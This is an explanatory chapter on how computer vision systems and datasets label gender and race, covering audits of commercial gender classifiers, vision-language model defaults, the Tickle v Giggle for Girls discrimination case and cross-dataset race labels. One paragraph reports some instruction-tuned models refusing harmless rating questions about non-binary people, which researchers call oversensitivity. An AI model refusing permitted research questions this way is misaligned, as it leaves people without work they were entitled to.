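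A dataset's narrow purpose is also hard to enforce after publication. Scheuerman and colleagues found that researchers had used Cohn-Kanade, a database without gender or race labels, to classify people's identities, and that others had added gender labels to Labelled Faces in the Wild, a well-known recognition database. To avoid this risk, Yang and colleagues withheld their gender, skin colour and age labels for individual pictures, since a wrong label could distress the person shown. Instead, they planned to offer a tool that returns a balanced selection of images. They acknowledge that withholding the labels also prevents other researchers from using them to measure whether a model makes more errors for one group than for another.

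## Gender classifiers tested against people's own descriptions

By the late 2010s, several companies rented out ready-made gender classifiers, so a programmer could have an app guess its users' gender without training a model. The app sent a photograph to the company's server, which returned "male" or "female", often with a score. Most tests of these products compared their answers with labels from observers. In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) compared the classifiers' answers with words people had used to describe themselves.

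### Ten services and two categories

Scheuerman and colleagues first examined what ten commercial services offered. Eight classified gender, all with two categories. Seven used "male" and "female" or the initials. The eighth, Clarifai, called its output "gender appearance" and used "masculine" and "feminine", which comes closer to naming perceived gender.

When a service reported a score, the winning category always received at least 0.5, as expected from a model that divides all its probability between two labels. Clarifai scored one photograph of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. An app that reads only the top label treats this near-tie the same as a score of 0.99. Microsoft, Face++ and the German company Baseapp returned no score at all, so their customers could not detect near-ties.

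Some of the same companies sold image tagging, which attaches words such as "beard", "toy" or "woman" to a picture. Clarifai gave the picture with the statue a score of 0.91 for "boy" and 0.904 for "girl", which suggests that each tag has its own yes-or-no test. A typical model of this kind turns a tag's raw score z into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)) independently of the other tags, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. This design could include tags for any number of genders, but the researchers found only tags such as "man" and "boy", and none such as "trans man".

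### Seven hashtags and four classifiers

The researchers asked seven queer, trans or non-binary contacts for words that people use for their own gender, then chose seven of the suggestions that were common as Instagram hashtags and had a fairly clear meaning. They collected recent public posts and kept 350 photographs for each hashtag, each with a single face that was at least three quarters visible and not heavily filtered. They ran all 2,450 photographs through the gender classifiers of Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. They counted "male" as correct for #man and #transman, and "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman.

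| Correct answers (%) | Amazon | Clarifai | IBM | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #woman | 99 | 95 | 99 | 100 | 98.3 |
| #man | 95 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 91 | 77 | 94 | 87 | 87.3 |
| #transman | 62 | 76 | 71 | 73 | 70.5 |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four classifiers, Clarifai's did best on trans men and worst on trans women, so the error rates depend on how each company built its model as well as on how people look. A company could easily overlook these errors. If one in a hundred people in its test set were trans, and its classifier performed like the average of the four, overall accuracy would fall only from about 98.0% to 97.8%.

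Scheuerman and colleagues derived the zeros from the labelling scheme alone, since a service that can only return "male" or "female" cannot correctly classify someone who is neither. The zeros therefore don't measure how well the services analyse faces.

Averaging the zeros with the measured rates would therefore be misleading. A perfect two-category classifier would have scored only 57.1% across all seven hashtags, because it could be right on only four of them, so the services' average of 50.5% doesn't mean they were guessing. Of the 49.5 points lost, 42.9 come from the missing categories and 6.6 from mistakes about the other four groups. A different number of non-binary hashtags would have changed that split even with the same classifiers.

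### Hashtags as ground truth

A hashtag is better evidence of gender identity than a stranger's guess because the person who posted the photograph chose it, but it is still rough evidence. Many posts carried two or more of the seven tags. Many trans men call themselves men, so the #man photographs do not show only cisgender men (men whose gender matches the one assigned to them at birth). Some trans women do not describe themselves as women, and some people who use #transman are also non-binary, yet the scoring treated one of the two labels as correct for all of them. Instagram had more than 36 million posts under #man, and presumably some people used the tag to reach viewers rather than to describe themselves.

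The sample is also selective. People who add #transman to a photograph have chosen to be visible as trans, and some of their captions discuss hormone treatment or distress at being taken for women. Trans men whom strangers always see as men may have less reason to use the tag, and 70.5% would then be too low an estimate for trans men in general. But the researchers removed blurred, filtered and partly hidden faces, which probably made the task easier than in ordinary use. Other researchers cannot check the photographs, because the team destroyed its copies to protect the people in them.

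These doubts affect the exact rates more than the pattern. All four services did at least 22 percentage points worse on #transman than on #man. Wrong hashtags could explain the average gap only if roughly a quarter of the #transman photographs showed someone who is not a man.

A more serious gap is that the study did not compare the classifiers with human judges. Strangers looking at the same photographs might also have taken three in ten of the trans men for women. The classifiers would then be reproducing perceived gender quite accurately and failing only to match people's own descriptions. Scheuerman and colleagues think it likely that the companies' training data left out trans people, or at least those who do not look conventionally male or female. The companies did not publish that data, and the results fit either explanation.

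### Errors that better data can reduce

A year earlier, in *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) had found large differences in accuracy by skin type and gender, using only two gender categories. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on their Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of 1,270 portraits of members of three African and three European parliaments. The products classified 87.9% to 93.7% of all portraits correctly, but misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits and at least 61% of the errors.

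The European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the photographs were consistent in quality. Microsoft's classifier misclassified only darker-skinned women there, labelling 23.8% of them "male". These errors are hard to defend whether the standard is perceived gender or self-description, since the two presumably match for most of these politicians.

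Error rates like these can fall quickly. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products in a 2019 paper, each company had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by more than 17 percentage points. Microsoft attributed its improvement partly to more varied training photographs. More photographs would not have raised accuracy for non-binary people above zero.

Trans men and trans women have a correct label in a two-category scheme, so more photographs of them might help, provided the labels come from the people themselves. If annotators label by sight and take a trans man for a woman, his photograph trains the model to repeat their mistake. Even with self-reported labels, the model must give the same answer for a woman and a trans man whose photographs it can't distinguish. Scheuerman and colleagues also point out the risk that somebody could use such data to train a model to identify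 trans people.

### Cues in the body and the background

As with ImageNet's categories, a model can learn gender labels from incidental features of the pictures. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues trained classifiers on altered versions of COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, with gender labels derived from the captions. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random picture labelled "female" a higher "female" score than a random picture labelled "male". Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

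| What the model could see | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| The person, with the background blacked out | 92.7 |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0 |
| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0 |

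A classifier given only three numbers for a picture's average colour predicted gender better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups of lighter-skinned people. Results on a second collection, OpenImages, were similar for colour (59.1%) and somewhat lower for the background (63.0%). The researchers describe an "incoherence of gender prediction", because a model's answer may reflect the colour of the scene rather than anything society regards as an expression of gender.

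The experiment shows which cues are available, but a model given an image of the whole person may hardly need the weaker ones. Blacking out the background lowered AUC by less than one point. COCO also consists of whole scenes, whereas the commercial products analysed faces. For faces, Scheuerman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the eyes, cheeks and lips mattered most, possibly because of makeup. But makeup does not consistently predict the image tags in their own examples. Microsoft's product tagged a trans man with eyeliner and red lipstick "woman", but it tagged a trans woman with fuchsia lipstick "boy".

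### Keyes's objection to the task

Keyes (2018) argues in *The Misgendering Machines* that lower error rates would not solve the problem. Keyes, a trans researcher of human-computer interaction, reviewed 58 papers on automatic gender recognition published in seven leading venues from 1995 to 2017. Of these, 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% treated it as unchangeable, and 60.3% treated it as something visible in the body. One team, surprised by a picture labelled "female", wrote that they suspected "a man in a wig!" and did not consider that the label might be right. The figure for unchangeability is the least certain, since few papers discussed the matter and Keyes often had to infer a view from a phrase. The figure for two categories required little interpretation because it is based on the labels themselves.

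Keyes then argues that a trans-inclusive gender recogniser is "a contradiction in terms". To be trans is to have a gender other than the one society assigned, so a person's own knowledge of their gender has to take precedence over what others infer. A gender recogniser can only infer gender from the outside. Adding trans people to its training data may make its output match their self-knowledge more often, but it would still assign people a gender without asking them.

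Keyes argues that even if every classifier makes some errors and trans people are few, errors concentrated on one group amount to discrimination, and that these errors fall on people whom other institutions already treat as exceptions. Some papers proposed using gender classifiers to alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom, which could end with a call to the police. Others proposed billboards that show cars to men and dresses to women.

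Misclassification is a problem even when gender recognition is meant to benefit people. VentureBeat's *A transgender AI researcher's nightmare scenarios for facial recognition software* reports that some ticket machines in Berlin used it to give women a discount on International Women's Day in 2019. If the machines had performed like the four classifiers on Instagram, about one trans woman in eight would have paid full price. The machines could have asked customers their gender instead. In advertising, the seller usually wants to know something other than gender. Scheuerman and colleagues note that a cosmetics company would do better to look for makeup, since that finds everyone who wears it.

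### Perceived gender as a target

Keyes's argument depends on reading the output as a claim about gender identity. Perceived gender is also real, and employers, shop assistants and strangers treat people according to it. In studies of that treatment, an observer's impression is the correct label, even when the person being labelled would reject it. Girrbach and colleagues defend their labels for web pictures in this way. They add that their method could entrench one set of social norms on a huge scale, and they restrict their analysis to groups because wrong labels harm individuals.

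This reply defends research on groups far better than it defends the bathroom alarm. The alarm acts on one person, and even an accurate reading of how she looks would not be a legitimate basis for deciding which bathroom she may use.

Some people want gender classifiers used on individuals, including themselves. Some blind people want image-description software to give them the impression of a stranger's gender that sighted people get at a glance. Some trans people have told interviewers that an automatic "female" or "male" label could be affirming. Scheuerman and colleagues found a smiling selfie by a trans woman who wrote that she was having a hard day because of dysphoria (distress about her gendered body or how others treat her). Microsoft tagged the picture "lady" and Clarifai tagged it "girl". They also found a trans woman who had spent an hour getting ready, and then someone in a shop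 called her "sir". Three of the classifiers labelled her "male".

Using a classifier to check one's own appearance creates a feedback effect. Suppose a trans woman runs her photographs through a classifier every week to learn whether strangers would see her as a woman. When the result is "male", she changes her hair or makeup until it becomes "female". The classifier's output now shapes how she presents herself, and if her later photographs enter a training set, they reinforce the pattern the model had already learned. This is a small example of how people change in response to being classified, which Ian Hacking described.

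She also has no good way to interpret the answer. IBM's and Clarifai's accuracy on trans women differed by 17 points, so two services could easily disagree about the same picture. A change in the answer may also come from the lighting or the pose. Scheuerman and colleagues warn that unexplained results could increase self-doubt, but they could not measure this because the people in their photographs never saw the output.

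### Companies that stopped selling gender labels

Three large American companies gave up gender labels between 2020 and 2023. Google's vision service had no separate gender classifier, but its image tags included "man" and "woman". In February 2020 Google told developers that it would use "person" instead. It said that nobody can infer gender from appearance and that such labels could reinforce unfair bias. IBM announced in June 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose software for recognising or analysing faces. This ended its gender classification too, although its stated concerns were mass surveillance and racial profiling. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its face service would no longer infer gender, age, emotion and several other attributes, citing the risk of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. It closed these features to new customers immediately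 and to existing customers a year later.

Amazon and Face++ still offered gender labels in 2025. Amazon's documentation described its label as a prediction from physical appearance that does not indicate gender identity, and advised against using it for decisions about a person's rights or access to services. This warning clarifies what the label represents, but it reaches only programmers, and an app's users may still see just "male" or "female".

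### Vision-language models as annotators

A developer can now get a gender label without buying a gender classifier. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, will usually give a gender label when asked, and the wording of the question replaces the labelling scheme.

Girrbach and colleagues used three models to label the web pictures in LAION-400M, instructing them to name a gender only when sure and when relevant cues were visible. All three gave the same answer for about 2.2 million of the 3 million image regions (73%), but roughly 736,000 of those answers were "unclear". The models agreed on "male" or "female" for only 1.44 million regions (48%).

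One of the three models had already sorted the candidate pictures into male, female and unclear, and the researchers drew a million from each group, so neither percentage describes web pictures in general. They attribute much of the disagreement to the "unclear" option, because there is no standard for how much evidence of gender is enough to label a picture male or female.

The study also used models to check human labels, the reverse of the usual practice. On FACET, an existing dataset with human labels for perceived gender, several models' classifications differed from the annotators' labels for 10% to 13% of the people. Girrbach and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that about 10% of the human labels were probably noise. Some surely were, because annotators make mistakes and some of the people were partly hidden. But if agreement among models is enough to reject an annotator's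 label, a label for perceived gender starts to measure how models classify people.

The researchers say they left out a non-binary category because pictures rarely contain reliable cues to it and because FACET's annotators used "nonbinary" for fewer than 1% of people. That percentage reflects how annotators perceived gender and does not show how many of the people in the pictures are non-binary.

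### Ambiguous pictures

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested what models do when a picture contains no evidence of gender. They generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, about 60 for each, and a human annotator discarded any with visible gender markers. They then asked four open models, small by current standards at seven to eight billion parameters, to describe what the person was doing and, separately, to guess in one word whether the person was male or female.

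Three of the four models almost never gave a gender when asked for a description. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, usually male. All four mostly answered "male" when asked to guess the gender, even for occupations in which most American workers are women.

| Occupation | Women among US workers (%) | "Male" guesses, range over four models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49 | 88–98 |
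| Florist | 66 | 82–88 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88–97 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72–97 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12–40 |

The pictures show nobody in particular, so no guess can be right or wrong about a person. The guesses still show a default, which matches neither the workforce's gender makeup nor the stereotype. When one model was prompted to reason first, its reasoning included the statement that people associate flower shops with women, but its answer was "male".

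The researchers also looked inside the models. A vision-language model turns a picture into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers at every layer of the network. For each patch, they found the 20 nearest entries in a list of gendered words such as "father" and "wife", and calculated

score = (female words − male words) / 20.

Fourteen female and six male words give a score of 0.4. Averaged over the patches with the strongest scores, pictures of hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers, but this lean fell sharply towards the end of the network. Pictures of firefighters and construction workers still leaned male at the end. Pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female score compared with blue ones.

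A score of this kind shows an association, but that association may not cause the answer, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested for causation by intervening directly. Removing the gender direction from the middle layers made "female" guesses rarer. Adding a female direction changed a "male" default to "female", while a random change of the same sort did not. These results suggest that the association is causal, although the word lists cover only two genders and the scores depend on one method of comparing patches with words. Photographs of real construction workers and nurses gave results similar to those from generated images.

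Few products would force a model to guess the gender of a florist whose face isn't visible. The more practical risk is that other software, such as image search, reuses a model's internal numbers without generating any text, so a neutral description offers no protection. The experiment also shows how much the prompt matters, since the same models that wrote "the person" produced a binary label when given only two options.

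### Gender in neutral descriptions

A common recommendation is that models describe visible features, such as short hair or a beard, and leave readers to infer gender. Scheuerman and colleagues proposed something similar for commercial image tags. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) tested whether such descriptions are neutral to readers.

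The study used 316 physical descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", from language models, volunteers and novels. Then 304 people in the United States rated, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has the feature. Each participant rated a given feature for only one of the three, so participants could not directly compare genders. For 53% of the descriptions, the ratings were significantly higher for one gender than for the others, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Raters agreed most about women and least about non-binary people, for whom there may be no widely shared idea of a typical appearance.

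The ratings make it doubtful that removing "he" and "she" removes gender from a description. A blind user who hears about a jawline may guess the person's gender from a stereotype, with less information than a sighted person has. But the ratings measure what people expect others to say, and participants saw each phrase without a picture or story. The ratings therefore do not show that "a chiseled jawline" leads a reader to a definite conclusion about a particular person.

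Wan and colleagues asked 16 language models the same questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, and the weakest had 0.17. The models avoided the ends of the scale, and their ratings matched the human ratings less well for men than for women or non-binary people.

Some models also declined to answer, mainly when the question was about non-binary people. A typical reply was that non-binary people can have any eye shape, like anyone else. Almost all of these refusals came from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions. The same open models rarely refused before that training. The researchers interpret the refusals as oversensitivity that affects a vulnerable group. The typical reply is true, but it is equally true of women and men, and the same models usually gave a number when asked about them.

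## The Giggle for Girls app and its gender check

The Australian social app Giggle for Girls used a gender classifier to decide who could join. In 2021 the software admitted Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, based on her photograph. Months later someone at the company, probably its founder, Sall Grover, looked at the same photograph, judged that it showed a man, and removed her. Tickle sued for discrimination and won, first in 2024 and more fully on appeal in 2026. Part of the dispute was about how to decide whether a gender classifier's answer is correct.

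### How the app checked its users

Grover had the idea for the app after therapy for sexual abuse. Her therapy had stressed the value of a support network. Bromwich (2024), the trial judge in *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)*, recounted that Grover wanted an online refuge where women could talk, look for flatmates and work, and date other women without harassment from men. A test version came out in February 2020, before the app had a gender check. It soon received more than 5,000 applications from people Grover judged to be male from their selfies, and she described similar waves roughly every three weeks. By September 2021 the app had about 20,000 users.

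Grover's father found the software, a gender-detection service from Kairos. A new user gave a phone number and took a selfie, which the software classified as female or male. The app let in users classified as female. Those classified as male saw a prompt to try again and could submit a different selfie. Giggle received no notice of the rejection.

Grover set the software below its maximum reliability. She testified that this made it less likely to reject women with poor photographs, while still keeping out most men. Bromwich accepted this evidence and wrote that the software "purportedly" detected gender with 94% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret because accuracy depends on who applies and on the threshold, the score a photograph must reach to be accepted, which a customer can usually set. The judgments contain no information about whose faces the 94% was based on, or how the errors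 were divided between women and men.

The proportion of men among the users an app like this admits depends heavily on how many men and women apply. Suppose the software accepted 98% of women's selfies and wrongly accepted 10% of men's. If 50 women and 5,000 men applied in a day, it would admit 49 women and 500 men. Repeated attempts would let in even more men. If each selfie gave a man an independent 10% chance of being accepted, he would have a 41% chance of getting in within five tries.

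### What moving the threshold changes

Suppose the software gives each selfie a score from 0 to 1 for how female the face looks, and six people apply.

| Applicant (invented) | Score | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender woman, clear photograph | 0.95 | admitted | admitted |
| Trans woman, Ana | 0.80 | admitted | admitted |
| Cisgender woman, dim photograph | 0.45 | rejected | admitted |
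| Cisgender man with long hair | 0.40 | rejected | admitted |
| Trans woman, Bea | 0.35 | rejected | admitted |
| Trans man with a beard | 0.10 | rejected | rejected |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3 lets in the woman with the dim photograph, as Grover intended, but also the long-haired man and Bea. Whether this makes the check more accurate depends on who should get in. If only people who were female at birth should, the number of correct decisions about the six applicants falls from three to two. If everyone who describes herself as a woman should, it rises from four to five.

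No cut-off gets all six people right, whether the standard is sex at birth or how they describe themselves. Moving the cut-off changes who is excluded, but the list is still ordered by how female each face looks to the model. To select by sex at birth, the check would have to admit the trans man at the bottom and reject Ana near the top. To follow people's own descriptions, it would have to admit Bea and reject the long-haired man, who scored higher.

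### Human review of the software's decisions

Grover testified that she, her mother and a friend took shifts reviewing the selfies of people the software had admitted, and blocked anyone who looked male. Bromwich thought Grover probably did nearly all of this work herself. Between 50 and 5,000 people a day were trying to join, and he inferred that a backlog had built up. A backlog would explain why Tickle, whom the software admitted in February 2021, could use the app until about September.

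Tickle then found she could no longer post or comment. When she emailed to ask why, Grover apologised, asked for her phone number and promised to look into it personally. Tickle kept following up politely. Grover used the number to find the selfie, saw what she called "a male person", blocked the number and did not restore the account.

Human review, which companies often present as a safeguard against a classifier's mistakes, mainly caught mistaken admissions at Giggle. Reviewers saw the people the software had let in, but a woman it had wrongly rejected had to notice the problem and write to the company. Grover said she admitted people who wrote in if they looked female and asked for another photograph if she was unsure. She also said the company at times received hundreds or even thousands of emails from "males", which it routinely deleted or left unread, so a woman's complaint could easily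 have been lost among them.

The reviewers also had no better evidence than the software, since they looked at the same selfie. They could correct an error caused by a blurred picture or a quirk of the model, but a selfie cannot establish someone's sex at birth, legal status or gender identity. Grover's disagreement with the software therefore does not show that the software was wrong.

### Facial appearance, sex at birth and the law

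Grover believed that Kairos detected biological sex. She called it "the digital equivalent of what human beings do every day in perceiving sex". This fairly describes perceived gender, which matches sex at birth for most people. But her standard for membership was sex at birth. In a 2020 blog post she wrote that she had at first wanted to admit "transitioned" trans women, but that from around June of that year Giggle's position was to admit no trans women. Her lawyers later told the appeal court that the app was open to trans men, although a check based on appearance might well reject them.

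The relevant law, Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, uses a broader standard. It defines gender identity as a person's gender-related identity, appearance, mannerisms or other gender-related characteristics, with or without regard to their designated sex at birth. It does not define "sex", and in 2013 Parliament removed its definitions of "man" and "woman" to prevent a narrow reading that would leave trans women unprotected. Tickle had lived as a woman since about 2017 and had surgery in 2019. In September 2020, five months before she joined the app, Queensland reissued her birth certificate, recording her sex as female.

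The software was wrong to admit Tickle by Grover's standard but right by the birth certificate. Its reading of her face was not unusual, since the commercial classifiers in Scheuerman and colleagues' study labelled most trans women "female". The appeal judges also saw the selfie, and two of the three wrote in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (Perry, Abraham and Kennett, 2026) that her hair and clothing presented her as a woman, but that some of her features might seem discordant with this.

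Giggle also submitted a report by the biologist Colin Wright. Its lawyers had asked him whether science could explain why Grover saw a male in the photograph. Bromwich read the report and found it unhelpful, because the legal meaning of "woman" is not confined to biology. Even a perfect account of how people recognise sex from faces would not have settled which standard the law applies.

### The rulings of 2024 and 2026

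Under Australian law, discrimination can be direct or indirect, but the same act cannot be both. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, such as gender identity, or because of a characteristic generally associated with people who have it. Indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that looks neutral but puts people with the attribute at a disadvantage.

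In August 2024 Bromwich found indirect discrimination. He held that the updated birth certificate was enough to make Tickle legally female, and that Giggle had required its users to look like cisgender women in their photographs, which put trans women at a disadvantage. He rejected the direct discrimination claim because Grover had probably not known that Tickle was trans and had removed her after quickly deciding that she looked male. He awarded A$10,000 in damages.

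Both sides appealed to the Full Court, a bench of three judges of the same court. In May 2026 Perry and colleagues found that removing Tickle from the app and refusing to readmit her were both acts of direct discrimination. They reasoned that appearance is part of gender identity under the Act, and that Grover had excluded Tickle because of facial features that people associate with trans women. A claim based on such a characteristic did not require Tickle to prove that Grover knew she was trans. In a joint judgment, Abraham and Kennett also rejected the idea that looking like a cisgender woman was a neutral condition. They found nothing to suggest that Grover cared how users looked except as a way to exclude people she did not consider women, and they called the supposed condition "a decision-making tool".

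The two judges also disagreed with Bromwich about the birth certificate. They held that a certificate issued under state law could not by itself determine the meaning of a federal Act, but that Tickle was a woman in the ordinary meaning of the word. They relied on a 1993 decision that ordinary Australian usage counted a trans woman who had undergone surgery as a woman, and on state and territory laws that now let people change their registered sex. Perry found it unnecessary to decide what "sex" means in the Act.

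The Full Court raised the damages to A$20,000, including A$8,000 for Grover's later conduct, which included repeatedly calling Tickle a man in court and publicly portraying her as a predatory male. The case then reached the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court. Its judgment, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), is dated 10 September.

### The arguments over the rulings

Grover and her company argued that they had excluded Tickle for her sex, not her gender identity. They said Grover saw a man in a photograph and would have removed any man, whatever his gender identity. They therefore wanted the court to compare Tickle's treatment with that of a cisgender man, which would show no difference. They also argued that if excluding somebody for looking male automatically counts as gender identity discrimination, Parliament's distinction between sex and gender identity disappears.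 Bromwich rejected their account of sex but agreed that direct discrimination required awareness of Tickle's gender identity, so it mattered whether Grover knew of it.

Tickle replied that such a requirement would protect anyone who refused to recognise trans women. Grover regarded trans women as men, so on this reading she could hardly ever discriminate against one for being trans. Trans people would also have to disclose private information to gain protection, and then prove what the other person had known. The Sex Discrimination Commissioner, from the Australian Human Rights Commission, assisted the court on the law without taking either side. The Commissioner argued that people mainly judge whether somebody else is a woman or a man by visible cues, so treatment based on those cues can be discrimination on the ground of gender identity.

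Perry and colleagues largely accepted these arguments and compared Tickle with a cisgender woman, who would have been allowed to stay. Their conclusion is easier to defend because Giggle had a policy of excluding trans women and used the selfies to enforce it. Grover's objection would be stronger if a company had no such policy and had only misjudged a face.

Giggle's other main defence was that the Act permits "special measures" to achieve equality between men and women, and that a refuge for women was one. Abraham and Kennett conceded that Giggle's reading of this provision was grammatical, and the more natural one if the subsection was read out of context. They rejected it because it would let a measure that helped one disadvantaged group exclude any other. The Commissioner's example was a women-only swimming class that barred lesbians. Giggle answered that the court's narrower reading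 would disqualify too many measures, since many that help one group incidentally disadvantage another. Perry thought this overstated, because such measures are usually neutral about other characteristics and the Act allows reasonable indirect discrimination.

Giggle also argued that the 1993 decision was wrong about the ordinary meaning of "woman". Abraham and Kennett replied that this was little more than assertion. They acknowledged that many people strongly object to calling anyone not born female a woman, but thought that acceptance of the wider usage had, if anything, grown since 1993. They also accepted that the Act may limit how far people can pursue some understandings of women's rights, and said it was not for the court to judge whether that was good.

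### Questions the courts left open

The courts did not decide whether Giggle was a special measure for women, because that defence could not have defeated a claim about gender identity. They also did not decide whether its condition on appearance was reasonable, because Giggle had not properly raised the point at trial. Abraham and Kennett left open whether the ordinary meaning of "woman" now also includes a trans woman who has not had surgery. In the public summary of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia stresses that nobody had argued that any of the Act's general exemptions applied, such as the one for services that by their nature can be provided only to members of one sex. Organisations can also apply for their own exemptions, so the ruling does not mean that every women-only service must admit trans women.

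The classifier's accuracy was not at issue, and the courts made no finding on it. Both acts of discrimination were human decisions about a person whom the software had let in. The rulings therefore do not establish whether the software was biased against trans women. They also do not settle whether a company may legitimately use a face to decide who gets access, even if the software reads faces accurately.

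The case would be harder if the software rejected a trans woman before any person saw her photograph. If the company had installed the software to keep trans women out, Perry and colleagues' reasoning suggests that she could claim direct discrimination even though nobody knew she was trans. If the company only wanted to keep out men and had not considered trans women, a court might treat the check as a neutral condition with unequal effects. The company could then try to show that the condition was reasonable, and the software's threshold and its error rates for different groups would be important evidence.

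## Race and skin tone labels

Almost all the datasets and products described so far sorted gender into the same two categories, but datasets with racial labels use different lists of categories. FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 photographs that researchers often use to test for unfairness, has seven: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle East and Latino. Other datasets have only four. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), crowdworkers sorted the FairFace photographs, a model trained on their answers sorted them again, and FairFace's creators rechecked the faces where the two differed.

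None of these lists fits Brazil. The Brazilian census has five "race/colour" categories, the largest of which is *parda* (45.3% of the population in 2022). *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026), a collection of videos of Brazilian politicians, keeps the Portuguese word because "mixed-race" would imply something about ancestry. *Parda* depends on appearance and social perception, and people of the same descent may legitimately choose different categories.

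It is easy to see when two datasets have different lists of racial categories, but harder to tell whether they use a shared category, such as "White", for the same groups of people.

### Four datasets compared on the same faces

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared how annotators assigned race in four face datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW). They used four categories that all the datasets share: Black, White, Asian and South Asian (sometimes called Indian). They trained a separate copy of the same neural network on 80% of each dataset. Each classifier should learn the unwritten rules its dataset's annotators used to assign race, so the researchers could compare those rules by giving all four classifiers the same face.

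| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset (%) | Average accuracy on the other three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RFW | 93.0 | 80.8 |
| BFW | 90.3 | 72.2 |
| FairFace | 85.7 | 81.0 |
| LAOFIW | 80.9 | 76.5 |

The rules clearly overlap, since the classifiers did better on other datasets than random guessing, which would be right about a quarter of the time with four categories. But every classifier was less accurate outside its own dataset, and the one trained on BFW dropped 18 points. BFW contains only 800 people, so that drop may simply be due to unfamiliar faces.

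Khan and Fu tested whether classifiers trained on different datasets disagree because the datasets have conflicting labeling rules or because the faces are unfamiliar. They split each dataset into thirds, trained a classifier on each third, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On average, three classifiers from one dataset agreed slightly more than the four classifiers from different datasets, although each was trained on only a third as many faces. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets have conflicting rules. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the average gain in kappa was between 2.6% and 9.4%, and the classifiers trained on thirds of LAOFIW agreed less than those from different datasets. Thirds of one dataset also share a source of photographs, which could make their classifiers agree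 for reasons unrelated to race.

The differences between categories were larger. Averaged over the four datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Kappa was only 0.44 for faces labelled White in FairFace.

Two of the datasets have several photographs of each person, which let Khan and Fu check whether the disagreements were random. The classifiers gave some people the same race in nearly every picture and repeatedly disagreed about others. If the disagreements came from odd lighting or poses, they would be spread thinly over many people.

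### Agreement as a sign of stereotypes

Khan and Fu suspected that "Black" only appears to be the category these datasets measure best, because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces. They collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two from each region that the categories refer to, and ran the four classifiers on them.

| Expected category | Group with higher agreement (kappa) | Group with lower agreement (kappa) |
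|---|---|---|
| Black | Gambian (0.89) | Ethiopian (0.58) |
| White | Icelandic (0.94) | Sardinian (0.49) |
| Asian | Korean (0.96) | Filipino (0.47) |
| South Asian | Bengali (0.70) | Balochi (0.35) |

Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa. If the datasets draw mainly on American photographs, they would include many faces like the Gambian ones and few like the Ethiopian ones. High agreement on "Black" would then show that the datasets leave out the people who are hard to place. Suppose classifiers agree on 98% of faces from one group and 50% of faces from another. If a category contains 95 faces from the first group and five from the second, overall agreement is still 95.6%.

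The exact values are unreliable because the samples are small, with 27 to 49 faces per group, and came from lists of public figures, festivals and travel photography, but the gaps are wide enough to take seriously.

The implications of these results for validity depend on what the labels are meant to measure. If "Black" means African descent, the classifiers are unreliable for Ethiopians. If it means the race an American stranger would perceive, the classifiers may disagree because strangers would too, and the label should partly capture a shared stereotype. Khan and Fu did not ask people to classify the same faces, so their results cannot settle which reading fits. In either case, agreement between classifiers, as measured by kappa, shows only that they follow similar rules.

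Some developers now use agreement between labels to choose their training data. Girrbach and colleagues kept a picture for their racial labels only if three models all assigned the race that its caption suggested. They acknowledge that no set of racial categories is objectively valid, and they wanted pictures with visual features commonly associated with each category. This suits a study of how models learn stereotypes, but a general classifier trained on such pictures would have few examples of people who don't look like the stereotype, and therefore little basis for classifying them.

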